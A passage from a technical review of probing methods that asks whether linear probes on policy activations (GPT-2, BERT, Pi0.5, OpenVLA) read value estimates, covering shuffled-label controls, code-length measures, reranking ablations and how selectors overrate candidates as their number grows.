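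$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $T$. They applied this to BERT, another language model, using fastText, a method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, as the simple alternative. For parts of speech, BERT's activations were more informative in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations they were more informative in all 11, by at most 12%. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for true gains, so the estimates depend on how much a probe can learn from limited data.

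For a value probe, the control function could keep only the task and the time step. If a model given only these two inputs leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty about success, and a model given all the activations leaves 0.55 bits, the gain is 0.25 bits. To study the choice between actions, the control function would keep only the state, so that any gain must come from information about the candidate actions.

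Pimentel and colleagues are right about information, but the first view is about how easy it is to read value from the activations. A chess position and a description of the two players may be enough to work out who will probably win, but a weighted sum of the pieces' locations gives only a rough estimate. If a weighted sum of a policy's activations gives a good estimate, the policy has already done part of the computation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of it. Their advice to use the most accurate probe suits people who only want a better agent, as long as they measure accuracy on new states.

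### When the network makes memorising easy

Hewitt and Liang treat a high control score as a sign that the probe can memorise. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that the score also depends on the network. They compared three ways to read parts of speech from the language model GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes, and the third trained a short sequence of artificial tokens that made GPT-2 output the tag itself. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-2's weights reset to random values.

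| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, so it seems to learn the most by itself. But on the random network it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.6%, and this suggests that it learns the least. The results conflict because every method predicted the random tags better from the trained network than from the random one. Training evidently made words easier to recognise, which raises the control score without any change in the probe.

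A value probe can have low selectivity because it has a lot of capacity or because the policy represents the task very clearly. A policy that represents both the task and value well could have lower selectivity than one that represents both poorly. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Comparing policies also requires a measure of how easily a probe can read task identity from each policy's activations.

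### How many bits the labels take

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Better predictions therefore shorten the message, but Bob also needs the probe to decode the labels.

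Their online code gets round this by having both people train the same probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction. Both then train on those labels and use the probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i}\log_2 p_{i}(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{activations})$$

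where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

For a value probe, each label could be which of two candidates at a state is better. Without a probe, 1,000 such labels take 1,000 bits to encode. Suppose that with one set of activations, a probe performs at chance for the first 100 pairs, then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. The first 100 labels take one bit each and the remaining 900 take 0.32 bits each, for a total of about 390 bits. With another set of activations, the probe performs at chance until it has trained on 800 pairs, then reaches the same 0.8, for a total of about 864 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but value is much easier to read from the first set of activations.

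In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length separated real labels from random ones even when accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-independent word embeddings, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels had a code length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the random labels never had the shorter code. Code length also differed more than accuracy between a trained ELMo and one with random weights above the embeddings. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

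Code length needs a baseline suited to the labels. If 90% of attempts succeed, a code based only on that rate takes 0.47 bits per label, so a probe that takes 0.45 bits adds very little. Pairs of candidates avoid this problem because either candidate is equally likely to come first.

### Three controls for value probes

Tasks, time steps, states and sometimes actions recur in a dataset for a value probe. Researchers can adapt Hewitt and Liang's idea in three ways, each removing a different kind of information from the labels.

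| Control | How to make the labels | What a much higher score on real labels rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random value per group | Draw one value for each task or time step and give it to every state in that group | The probe only recognises the group and remembers a value for it |
| Candidate shuffle | Shuffle the outcomes among the candidates at each state | The score comes only from recognising good and bad states |
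| Matched-state shuffle | Shuffle the outcomes among states with the same task and time step | The score comes only from the task and the time elapsed |

Suppose a robot has four tasks, and their random values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Every state in the drawer task gets 0.9, including those from failed attempts. If a probe explains 75% of the variation in the real labels and 70% in the random ones, it has ample capacity to recognise tasks and memorise a value for each. This doesn't prove that it did so with the real labels. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a predictor given only the task explained none of the variation, so memorising tasks couldn't have helped, even if a control probe scored well. The test states must also come from tasks in the training data, because a probe can't predict the random value of a task it hasn't seen. The same control works for actions that recur, such as common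 tokens, if each action keeps the same random value wherever it occurs.

Suppose three candidates at a state have success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which the candidate shuffle might reassign as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is still 0.4, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn that this is a fairly poor state, but not which candidate is best. If the probe's pooled AUROC is 0.90 on real labels and 0.88 on shuffled ones, recognising states could explain nearly all of the score. Pairwise accuracy on the shuffled labels should be close to 50%. When states have only two candidates, the shuffle should leave about half of the pairs unchanged, because swapping every pair would train the probe to prefer the worse candidate.

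For four attempts at moving a plate, all at step 50, the matched-state shuffle might turn labels of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.7 into 0.5, 0, 0.7 and 0. The average stays at 0.3, so a probe still benefits from recognising the task and step, but not from recognising which attempt is going well. Shuffling each time step separately also breaks the connection between successive labels in an attempt. *Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves this connection by exchanging whole series of labels between sequences. On a bracket-matching task, control probes trained on exchanged series stayed at about 24.2% accuracy, the level that position alone gives, while the real probes reached 100%.

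Labels should be shuffled within groups that preserve whatever the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation for the probe's score. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of proteins, shuffles labels within each protein so that every protein keeps its share of positive labels. Shuffling across proteins would also change those shares and lower the score that the real probe has to beat. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether activations add information beyond the model's outputs, which shuffles labels within blocks of ten examples that have similar outputs. None of the apparent gains fully passed this test.

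### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls of this kind on labels that resemble values. They had two language models solve 9,120 questions from 25 tasks step by step. They then copied the activations from each reasoning token into a new run, in which the model had to answer immediately. The new run gave the right answer for 17% of reasoning tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict from the activations alone whether the new run would give the right answer, and tested it on new questions.

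Copying worked more often for tokens early in the reasoning than for later ones, so a probe could do well just by reading a token's position. The origin control gives every state at a given position the same random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so each position keeps its exact success rate. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

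| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more informative here than the origin control. Knowing how often each position succeeds raises its scores only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real probes' success. The origin control scores higher because its labels depend entirely on position, whereas real success depends on it only slightly. All 50 probes had positive selectivity against the within-position control. The weakest was Qwen's probe for judging causes, with an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042.

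However, neither control accounts for differences between questions. The AUROC pools states from many questions, and the within-position shuffle moves labels from one question to another, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would beat this control comfortably. Mehrafarin and Konstas could rule that out by shuffling labels among nearby positions in the same question. They used the real probe's penalty on large weights for every control probe. Tuning the penalty separately for each control probe might have raised the control scores a little and lowered the selectivities.

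### Repeating the whole search

A control has to retrain the probe. If researchers keep the trained probe and randomise only the test labels, as Zhang and colleagues did with their pairs, every probe scores about 50%, even one that has memorised the tasks or benefited from a leak. Retraining shows how well the fitting procedure can score when there is no real signal to learn.

The control also has to repeat every choice the researchers made by looking at scores, such as the layer, probe size and penalty. Otherwise, like Yang and colleagues' controls, it leaves out the luck of picking the best of many probes. The medical study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, shows how large this effect can be. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of 16 combinations of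 model and writing style. The real probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770, so they still beat the best shuffled-label score, but by a much smaller margin than they beat the average.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a complete procedure for true and false statements in pairs. The researchers swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, rerun everything, including the search over 29 layers, and record the best score. They do this $B$ times and compute

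$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that match or beat the real score}}{B+1}$$

With 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real score, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Each shuffle should apply to all layers at once, as in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, so that neighbouring layers give similar results, as they do with real labels.

Running hundreds of complete searches on shuffled labels takes little compute with ridge regression. The predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations, the penalty and the split, so researchers can compute that matrix once and apply it to every shuffled set of labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) estimates that 1,000 shuffles of 2,000 examples at 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its predictions aren't a linear function of the labels.

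### When shuffled labels beat chance

In Kirin's study of a looped model, probes trained on shuffled labels chose a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 19% for shuffled labels, where guessing gives 6%. With thousands of test examples, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Researchers should repeat the shuffle many times, because a single shuffle can mislead even when the experiment has no flaw. Suppose the right answer is the longer one in most pairs, and the activations vary mainly with length. A probe trained on shuffled labels may happen to favor longer answers or shorter ones. When tested on the real labels, it might get 80% after one shuffle and 20% after the next, although the average over many shuffles is 50%. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*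 (2026), a probe that distinguished two kinds of dementia had an AUROC of 0.670. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099. On a larger dataset, the standard deviation was only 0.010, and none of the 100 shuffled scores came near the real score of 0.793.

If the average over many shuffles is still above chance, three further tests can help find the cause:

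| Input to the probe | Labels | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random noise for each example | Real | The true chance level is higher than assumed, perhaps because one label is more common, or the scoring has a fault |
| The policy's activations | Shuffled, at one layer chosen in advance | Choosing the best layer isn't the cause |
| The policy's activations | One random value per question or state | Examples from the same question or state are in both the training and the test data |

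The last test can find leaks that an ordinary shuffle misses. When ten examples come from one question and each gets its own random label, training on nine of them doesn't help a probe predict the tenth, but it helps a lot if all ten share a label, as they often do in real data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their pipeline with noise, shuffled labels, and a feature that contained the outcome itself. That feature should score near 1, and if it doesn't, the pipeline is missing a signal that is there.

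When the cause is the search or an unusual chance level, researchers can keep the real score but should compare it with the distribution of shuffled scores instead of with 50%. If the cause is a leak, they have to fix the split and start again. Subtracting the control score isn't enough, because the leak may help more with real labels than with random ones.

### What a selective probe may be reading

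A value probe that clearly beats all three controls has learned a real connection between activations and outcomes that carries over to new states, which is more than a stored value for each task or a way to tell good states from bad ones. If it also correctly ranks more than 50% of candidate pairs from the same state, it can help choose actions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is too strong for value probes. For example, a probe might predict success from the distance between a robot's gripper and the plate. That distance doesn't help predict random task labels or shuffled outcomes, so the probe will be highly selective even if the policy never estimates its chances of success. A probe on a general-purpose image encoder could pass the same tests.

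A probe that reads surface features can also pass a shuffled-label control. If shorter answers are usually right, a probe that reads length will rank candidates well with real labels and at chance with shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore combines shuffled labels with a classifier that uses only short sequences of letters from the text. The classifier tests whether the model's activations matter to the probe's score, since shuffling tests only whether the labels do.

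Researchers could better distinguish the first two views by measuring code lengths in the feature swap described earlier. If a probe predicts well after 100 labelled pairs using the policy's activations but needs 10,000 using an embedding model's, the policy has already computed much more of the value estimate than the embedding model has. If both need about 100, the policy's activations are no better for predicting value than a general description of the situation, however selective the probe is.

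## What a reranking gain shows about the probe

A value probe is only one part of the selector that uses it. The selector also draws several candidate actions, may replan more often than the policy normally does, and sometimes tries the candidates in a simulator or adds another score to the probe's. Any of these can raise success even if the probe has learned nothing, so comparing the whole selector with the ordinary policy doesn't show what the probe contributed. Researchers can find out with a reranking ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the selector while keeping the candidates the same.

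### What else a selector changes

If a policy draws its candidates independently, one picked at random has the same distribution as a single ordinary sample, so extra samples don't help by themselves. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this fact as a check in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained a small verifier to choose between two movements proposed by the robot policy Pi0.5. Over 600 simulated attempts per method, the policy succeeded 78.8% of the time with one sample, 77.5% with a random choice of two, and 82.3% with the verifier. The first two figures should differ only by chance, and their gap is well within the noise. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) reports a similar match for a model that answers questions about videos. The model's first answer was right 44.0% of the time, and a random choice among five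 was right about 43%.

This reasoning fails when the policy normally takes its most probable action instead of sampling one. Random choice can then do better or worse than ordinary decoding, so an experiment needs both as baselines.

Robot policies usually output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and selectors often execute only the start of it before sampling again. Replanning more often can raise or lower the success rate. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 75.9% of the time when it replanned after every action and 53.9% when it replanned after every 50. In *SnapFlow* (2026), Pi0.5 succeeded 97% of the time when it executed ten actions before replanning, 90% with five and 77% with one.

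Some selectors also combine several scores. The one in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) adds up a learned value, a penalty for disagreement among several value models, and the action's log-probability under the policy. If such a selector improves results, the gain could come from the log-probability rather than the learned value.

A selector may improve results just by taking the choice away from the policy, even if it chooses at random. *HESP* (2026) measured this effect in language models that investigate alerts by running diagnostic checks. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 56 percentage points more of its cases when random checks replaced its own choices, because those choices were worse than random. With random checks, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters completed 22 and 28 points fewer, respectively. For the small model, ranking the checks added another 31 points over random choice.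 If the ranking had been compared only with the small model's own choices, both gains would have been attributed to it.

### Arms that separate the causes

Each arm of an ablation uses a different rule to choose from the same candidates.

| Arm | How it chooses | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | Takes the policy's usual action, replanning as often as the other arms | The starting point |
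| Random choice | Picks any candidate with equal probability | The effect of sampling, compared with ordinary decoding |
| A rival signal alone | Uses only log-probability, length or simulator reward, for example | Whether a cheaper signal does as well |
| The selector without the probe | Keeps every other part | What the probe adds to the other parts |
| The selector with a probe trained on shuffled outcomes | Keeps every part, but the probe has nothing real to learn | Whether the gain depends on real outcome labels |
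| Oracle | Takes the candidate with the best measured outcome | The most that any selector could gain |

Comparing the probe with random choice matters even for language models. In Yang and colleagues' online test of token choices, the probe clearly beat ordinary sampling, but its smaller lead over random plausible tokens could have been chance. Comparing the probe with rival signals matters too. In Kirin's study, a selector that used only length and format did as well as the probe on the first set of finished answers.

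Testing the probe alone doesn't show how much the selector depends on it. If the probe and log-probability make nearly the same choices, each works well alone, but removing either one barely changes the result. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) describes a design that ranks the same pool of tool calls by a probe's score, by log-probability, or by a weighted sum of the two. It picks the best strategy on four fifths of the training data and applies it to the remaining fifth, so a lucky pick doesn't inflate the result.

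*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that a verifier that reads the candidates can beat majority voting by solving the question better than the original model, rather than by judging the candidates well. A probe that loses to such a verifier may therefore still be the better judge of candidates.

A selector with meaningless scores should do exactly as well as random choice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how a good selector declines to that level. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and 20.9% of them were correct. A perfect verifier picked a correct solution for 77.2% of problems. That figure fell to 53.1% when the researchers flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, and to 28.7% when they flipped 30%. With half the verdicts flipped, it was 21.1%, about the same as a random pick. If a probe trained on shuffled outcomes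 does clearly better than random choice, something else in the selector is helping or there is a leak.

Candidates are identical across arms only at a single decision. In a long episode, the first different choice leads to different states, and so to different candidates. Researchers can avoid this by saving the simulator's state, trying each candidate from it, and letting the same policy continue every time. This measures the effect of one choice rather than the total effect of many, as a test over whole episodes would.

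### The share of available gain

A gain of five points is impressive if a perfect selector would gain six, and much less so if it would gain 40. The share of available gain accounts for this:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

The share is 1 for a perfect selector, 0 for one that matches random choice, and negative for one that does worse. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) uses a related gap, between the oracle and a reference answer, as an upper limit on what any selector can add.

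Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, provide the numbers for an example. A simulated robot has to grasp a moving bottle and chooses among 16 planned movements. A random choice succeeds 47.5% of the time, their best selector in this test 68.8%, and an oracle 85.4%. The selector's share is therefore

$$\frac{68.8-47.5}{85.4-47.5}=\frac{21.3}{37.9}=0.56$$

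It achieved a little over half of the possible improvement. The other 16.6 points are its average regret.

The result depends on how the oracle works. Suppose 16 actions each lead to success half the time, so the choice between them doesn't matter. If researchers try each action once and let the oracle pick one that happened to succeed, the oracle will succeed almost every time. The available gain will look like 50 points when it is really zero. Hong and colleagues avoided this by executing every movement three times, letting the oracle choose from the results of two executions, and scoring its choice on the third. Finished mathematics solutions don't have this problem, because each one is already right or wrong when it is chosen. In the flipped-verdict experiment, the share was 57% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 14% with 30% flipped. Majority voting, which was right 45.5% of the time,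 had a share of 44%.

Researchers should also report the gain in points, because when the oracle is barely better than random choice, the share's denominator is close to zero and a few lucky episodes can change the share greatly.

### Robot policies that learned only to imitate

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of whether a value probe can improve a policy's choices. They studied robot policies that were trained to imitate successful movements but not to estimate success. The researchers first tested how well probes could predict the outcome of simulated attempts, then used one probe to choose movements.

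The first test used 311,719 camera frames from LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated household tasks. The table gives the share of label variation that each probe explained, for new attempts at familiar tasks and for tasks missing from the training data. Each row uses the best layer or feature from its source. OpenVLA, Pi0.5, SmolVLA and Pi0 are robot policies, and DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose image encoders.

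| Source of the features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Readings from the robot's own body | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Elapsed time | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probes clearly captured more than the task or the time, but most of what they captured was also available without a robot policy. On unseen tasks, DINOv2 was only 0.04 behind the best policy, and a random projection explained about 70% as much as Pi0.5. Choosing the best layer also favours the policies, because they have several layers to choose from and the image encoders have one entry each. By the logic of the feature swap described earlier, these results fit the second view better than the first.

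Pi0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which doesn't receive the instruction, so they can't represent the chance of completing that particular instruction. Pi0, a policy from the same family, did worse than a random projection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its activations are so specialised for producing movements that they have lost information about the outcome. If so, a policy can generate movements without keeping value in a form that a linear probe can read.

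### Pairs from the same task and moment

The two frames in each matched pair described earlier come from the same task and time step, and their labels differ by at least 0.20. Ten probes trained on Pi0.5's activations ordered an average of 92.2% of the 4,605 pairs correctly, with individual probes ranging from 89.6% to 94.2%.

The control for this test adds little. Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as the better one, without retraining the probe, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would for any probe. Comparing Pi0.5 with DINOv2 and the random projection on the same pairs would have been more useful. Zhang and colleagues report this test only for Pi0.5, so we don't know whether an image encoder would also have reached 92%.

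They also checked whether the probe's score depended on the instruction by swapping in a different one while keeping the image the same. The score did change, but not in the way an estimate of success would. The robot had been working on the original task, so such an estimate should usually fall after the swap. In three runs, the original instruction got the higher score in 54%, 45% and 37% of pairs. In the first run, the figure was 91% for putting a bottle on a wine rack but only 16% for opening a middle drawer. The average score changed by more than 1 on both tasks, although the training labels ranged only from 0 to 1. Unfamiliar combinations of image and instruction can therefore push the probe's score far outside its normal range.

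### New tasks in RobotWin

Performance on unseen tasks was much worse in a second benchmark, RobotWin. Probes on three sets of Pi0.5 features had an R², the share of variation in the labels that they explained, of 0.83 to 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.78 to −0.93 on unseen ones. A negative R² means that the probe's squared errors were larger than those from always predicting the average, here almost twice as large.

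A probe with large errors can still choose well if it orders the options correctly, but the ordering was also poor. The rank correlation between scores and labels was 0.11 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. On a third benchmark, CALVIN-D, OpenVLA's features explained 30% of the variation on familiar tasks but 4% on unseen ones.

The probes seem to have learned which features go with success on particular RobotWin tasks. If Pi0.5 had a single, general estimate of success, a probe that found it on some tasks should have worked on others. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as a limit and don't claim that their probes transfer reliably to new tasks.

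### Using the probe to choose movements

The online experiment used three LIBERO-Goal tasks on which Pi0.5 usually failed. Zhang and colleagues compared three arms:

- **Greedy** executes the policy's whole decoded chunk before replanning.
- **Random** samples 16 chunks, picks one at random, executes its first five actions and replans.
- **Guided** samples 16 chunks, tries the first five actions of each in the simulator, returns to the starting state and executes the candidate that the selector prefers.

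| Task | Attempts per arm | Greedy | Random | Guided | Guided vs. random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% | p = 0.003 |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% | p = 0.026 |
| Middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% | Within noise |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which counts only the matched pairs of attempts in which one arm succeeded and the other failed. In the first round, which had 150 attempts per arm on each task, the guided arm succeeded 42.4% of the time overall, compared with 36.9% for random choice and 31.1% for greedy decoding. The difference between guided and random choice had a p-value of 0.061, which the researchers call borderline.

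The second round covered only push plate and wine rack. If the researchers had chosen those tasks because the first results looked good, the combined figures would be too high. Subtracting the first round from the totals removes that bias and leaves 133 successes in 300 attempts for the guided arm and 99 for the random arm. This gain of 11 points is larger than the 7 points on the same tasks in the first round, so the guided selector seems to be better than random choice on these tasks.

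### What produced the gain

On push plate, the guided arm beat greedy decoding by 17.7 points, but random choice, which doesn't use the probe, accounts for 7.0 of them. Those 7.0 points probably come from replanning every five actions or from chance, because picking one of 16 samples at random shouldn't help on its own. Testing greedy decoding with replanning every five actions would show how much replanning contributes. On the other two tasks, random choice and greedy decoding were about equal.

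The remaining 10.7 points don't all belong to the probe either. The guided selector has two rules:

1. If any candidates complete the task in the simulator within their five actions, it picks the one among them with the highest probe score.
2. Otherwise, it picks the candidate with the highest sum of simulator reward and probe score, after putting both on the same scale.

The random arm uses neither the simulator's success signal nor its reward. The comparison lacks an arm that runs the guided selector without the probe. That arm would keep the candidates that succeed in the simulator and otherwise choose by reward, breaking ties at random. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 10.7 points comes from the probe.

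The first rule could raise the success rate a lot on its own. Suppose the robot comes close to finishing and makes ten more decisions there, and each sampled movement has a 2% chance of completing the task. If it executes one random sample each time, it finishes in 18% of attempts ($1-0.98^{10}$). If it can try 16 samples in the simulator each time, it finishes in 96% ($1-0.98^{160}$), because only one of the 160 needs to work and the simulator identifies it without a probe. In Gao and colleagues' household games, a similar rule that took any action that finished the task added only 2.6 points, so the effect could be large or small.

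The second rule is more favourable to the probe. If the simulator gives no reward until the task is complete, as in many benchmarks, all the remaining candidates have the same reward and the probe alone determines the choice. The missing arm would then choose at random until a candidate succeeded in the simulator, and any gain over that arm would come from the probe.

Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as one component of the selector, but they also write that "what the probe does is reliably find" the better movements. Their experiment shows that the selector as a whole does this. To show that the probe is responsible, they would need to run the selector without the probe. To show that Pi0.5's activations matter, they would also need to run it with a probe on DINOv2's features, which predicted outcomes nearly as well.

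A probe trained on shuffled outcomes would be a useful extra arm, but it can't replace the selector without a probe. The second rule would add the shuffled probe's meaningless scores to the reward, which could make the choices worse. The real probe might then beat the shuffled one even if the reward alone would have done as well as the real probe.

The researchers also tried to train a scorer that imitated the selector's preferences but needed less computation. On a top-drawer task, it succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 for random choice. On the middle drawer, it succeeded in 23, compared with 25 for random choice. A similar scorer for RobotWin ordered only 52.4% of candidate pairs correctly. The gain has therefore been hard to reproduce without the simulator.

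Zhang and colleagues call the signal "value-like" because they trained the probe on the outcomes of finished attempts, and they don't claim that the policy contains a true value function. They say the gains depend on the task and present the selector as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical controller. The selector took 482 seconds per push-plate attempt, compared with 230 for random choice and 22 for greedy decoding. With that much time and a simulator, a robot could rehearse about 20 complete attempts and then repeat one that succeeded, so a fair test of practical usefulness would compare the selector with that method.

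### When every candidate leads to the same result

A selector can change the outcome only if some candidates succeed and others fail. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They are a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who probed for errors in mathematics. They studied Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that proposes movements, predicts images of the results and estimates their value. They saved 48 states from 12 attempts at four simulated tasks, tried 16 candidates from each state, and let the same policy continue after each one.

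Only six of the 48 states had both successful and failed candidates. In the other 42, every candidate led to the same result, so a perfect selector would have done no better than a useless one.

Random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time and the oracle 79.2%. Choosing by Cosmos Policy's value estimate succeeded in 66.7% of states, as did choosing with a vision-language model that judged progress from the predicted images. Choosing by a simple measure of similarity between the current and predicted images succeeded in 68.8%. The oracle's whole advantage comes from the six mixed states, where on average only 17.7% of candidates succeeded. The researchers tried each candidate once, so some of that advantage may be due to luck in the later movements, which no selector could have predicted.

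The value estimate chose a failing candidate in all six mixed states, but random choice would also have done so 31% of the time, given the number of successful candidates in each. The sample is also too small to show that a selector is good. To beat random choice at the usual 5% level, a selector would have to be right in at least four of the six states. One that was right half the time in mixed states, a big improvement on 17.7%, would reach four only 34% of the time.

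Even these figures are too optimistic, because the six states aren't independent. The states come from only three attempts, and four of the six come from one attempt at turning off a stove. Without that attempt, the available gain falls from 10.3 to 4.0 points.

Detecting a weak selector would take a far larger experiment. Suppose a selector is right in 25% of mixed states, compared with 17.7% for random choice. It would capture about 9% of the available gain, the same share as Yang and colleagues' token probe. Researchers would need about 185 independent mixed states to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over random choice. If one state in eight is mixed, they would have to test about 1,500 states.

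A second experiment used 64 states, each from a different attempt, and 13 of the states were mixed. Random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, the value estimate 51.6%, and the oracle 59.4%. The value estimate's advantage of 1.4 points had a range of −2.8 to 5.8 and depended on how the researchers broke ties. They had taken the first of the tied candidates, and choosing among them at random reduced the value estimate's success to 50.3%. The vision-language model's top score was tied in 33 of the 64 states, so its result is weak evidence of how well it ranks candidates.

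Making the candidates more varied doesn't necessarily help, because very different movements can all fail. When Yuan and colleagues picked sets of four whose movements were as different as possible, the average difference between movements rose by about a third, but the oracle's success rate stayed at 72.9%.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by comparing selectors in the same saved states. A state where all candidates have the same result then adds exactly zero to the difference between two selectors. If each selector runs its own episodes, luck in those states adds noise. Some studies leave out such states. For example, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores its selectors only on problems with both right and wrong solutions. On a number puzzle with 3,483 such problems, the error rate was 24.7% with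 majority voting and 3.1% with the paper's verifier. Such figures are good for comparing selectors, but they overstate the improvement a user would see over all problems.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the guided selector didn't help on the middle-drawer task, perhaps because the probe ranked the 16 candidates badly or because none of them was much better than the others. An oracle arm would have distinguished these explanations.

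### Why more candidates can make things worse

A selector with more candidates has more chances to find a good action, but also more chances to find one that its score overrates. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested this in a problem simple enough that the true value of every action can be calculated. A point on a plane has to move towards a goal, and an action's value is the negative of the distance left after the move. The critics trained only on short moves, but 71% of the candidates were longer than any of these.

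Three of the critics learned mainly to distinguish goals that an action leads towards from unrelated goals. On a separate set of simulated robot tasks, two of them did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. But choosing an action requires comparing actions for the same goal. With 256 candidates, the three critics had average regrets of 0.64, 0.86 and 0.98, compared with 0.57 for random choice. Their shares of the available gain were therefore negative, from −13% to −72%. As the number of candidates grew, the critics' scores for the chosen actions rose while the actions' true values fell. A fourth critic, which had learned to predict value, had a regret of 0.08, a share of 86%.

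The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 1% of the actions a policy samples are bad but get higher scores than all the good ones. The probability that a set of $K$ candidates contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.01)^K$$

Suppose 1% of actions are bad but the probe scores them above all others. The chance that at least one candidate is such an action is 1% for one candidate, 15% for 16 and 92% for 256. The selector picks a bad action whenever one is present, so a rare scoring error leads to frequent bad choices when there are many candidates. The error would barely change the probe's average accuracy because it affects only 1% of actions.

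Value probes are vulnerable for the same reason. A probe's score is the true value plus an error, so the candidate with the highest score tends to have a high value, a large positive error, or both. Suppose the true values of the candidates at a state have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the probe's errors are independent of them and have a standard deviation of 20. If both follow bell curves, the best-scoring of 16 candidates will score about 40 points above average, but its true value will be only about 8 points above average.

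This kind of error makes the probe overconfident about its choices, but it doesn't make adding candidates harmful. Suppose values and scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Let $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviation of the true values and $m_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The selected action is then better than average by $\rho\, m_K\, \sigma_V$, and the oracle's choice is better by $m_K\, \sigma_V$, so the probe's share of the available gain is $\rho$ for any number of candidates. If the share falls as $K$ grows, the probe's highest scores must be less reliable than its scores in general.

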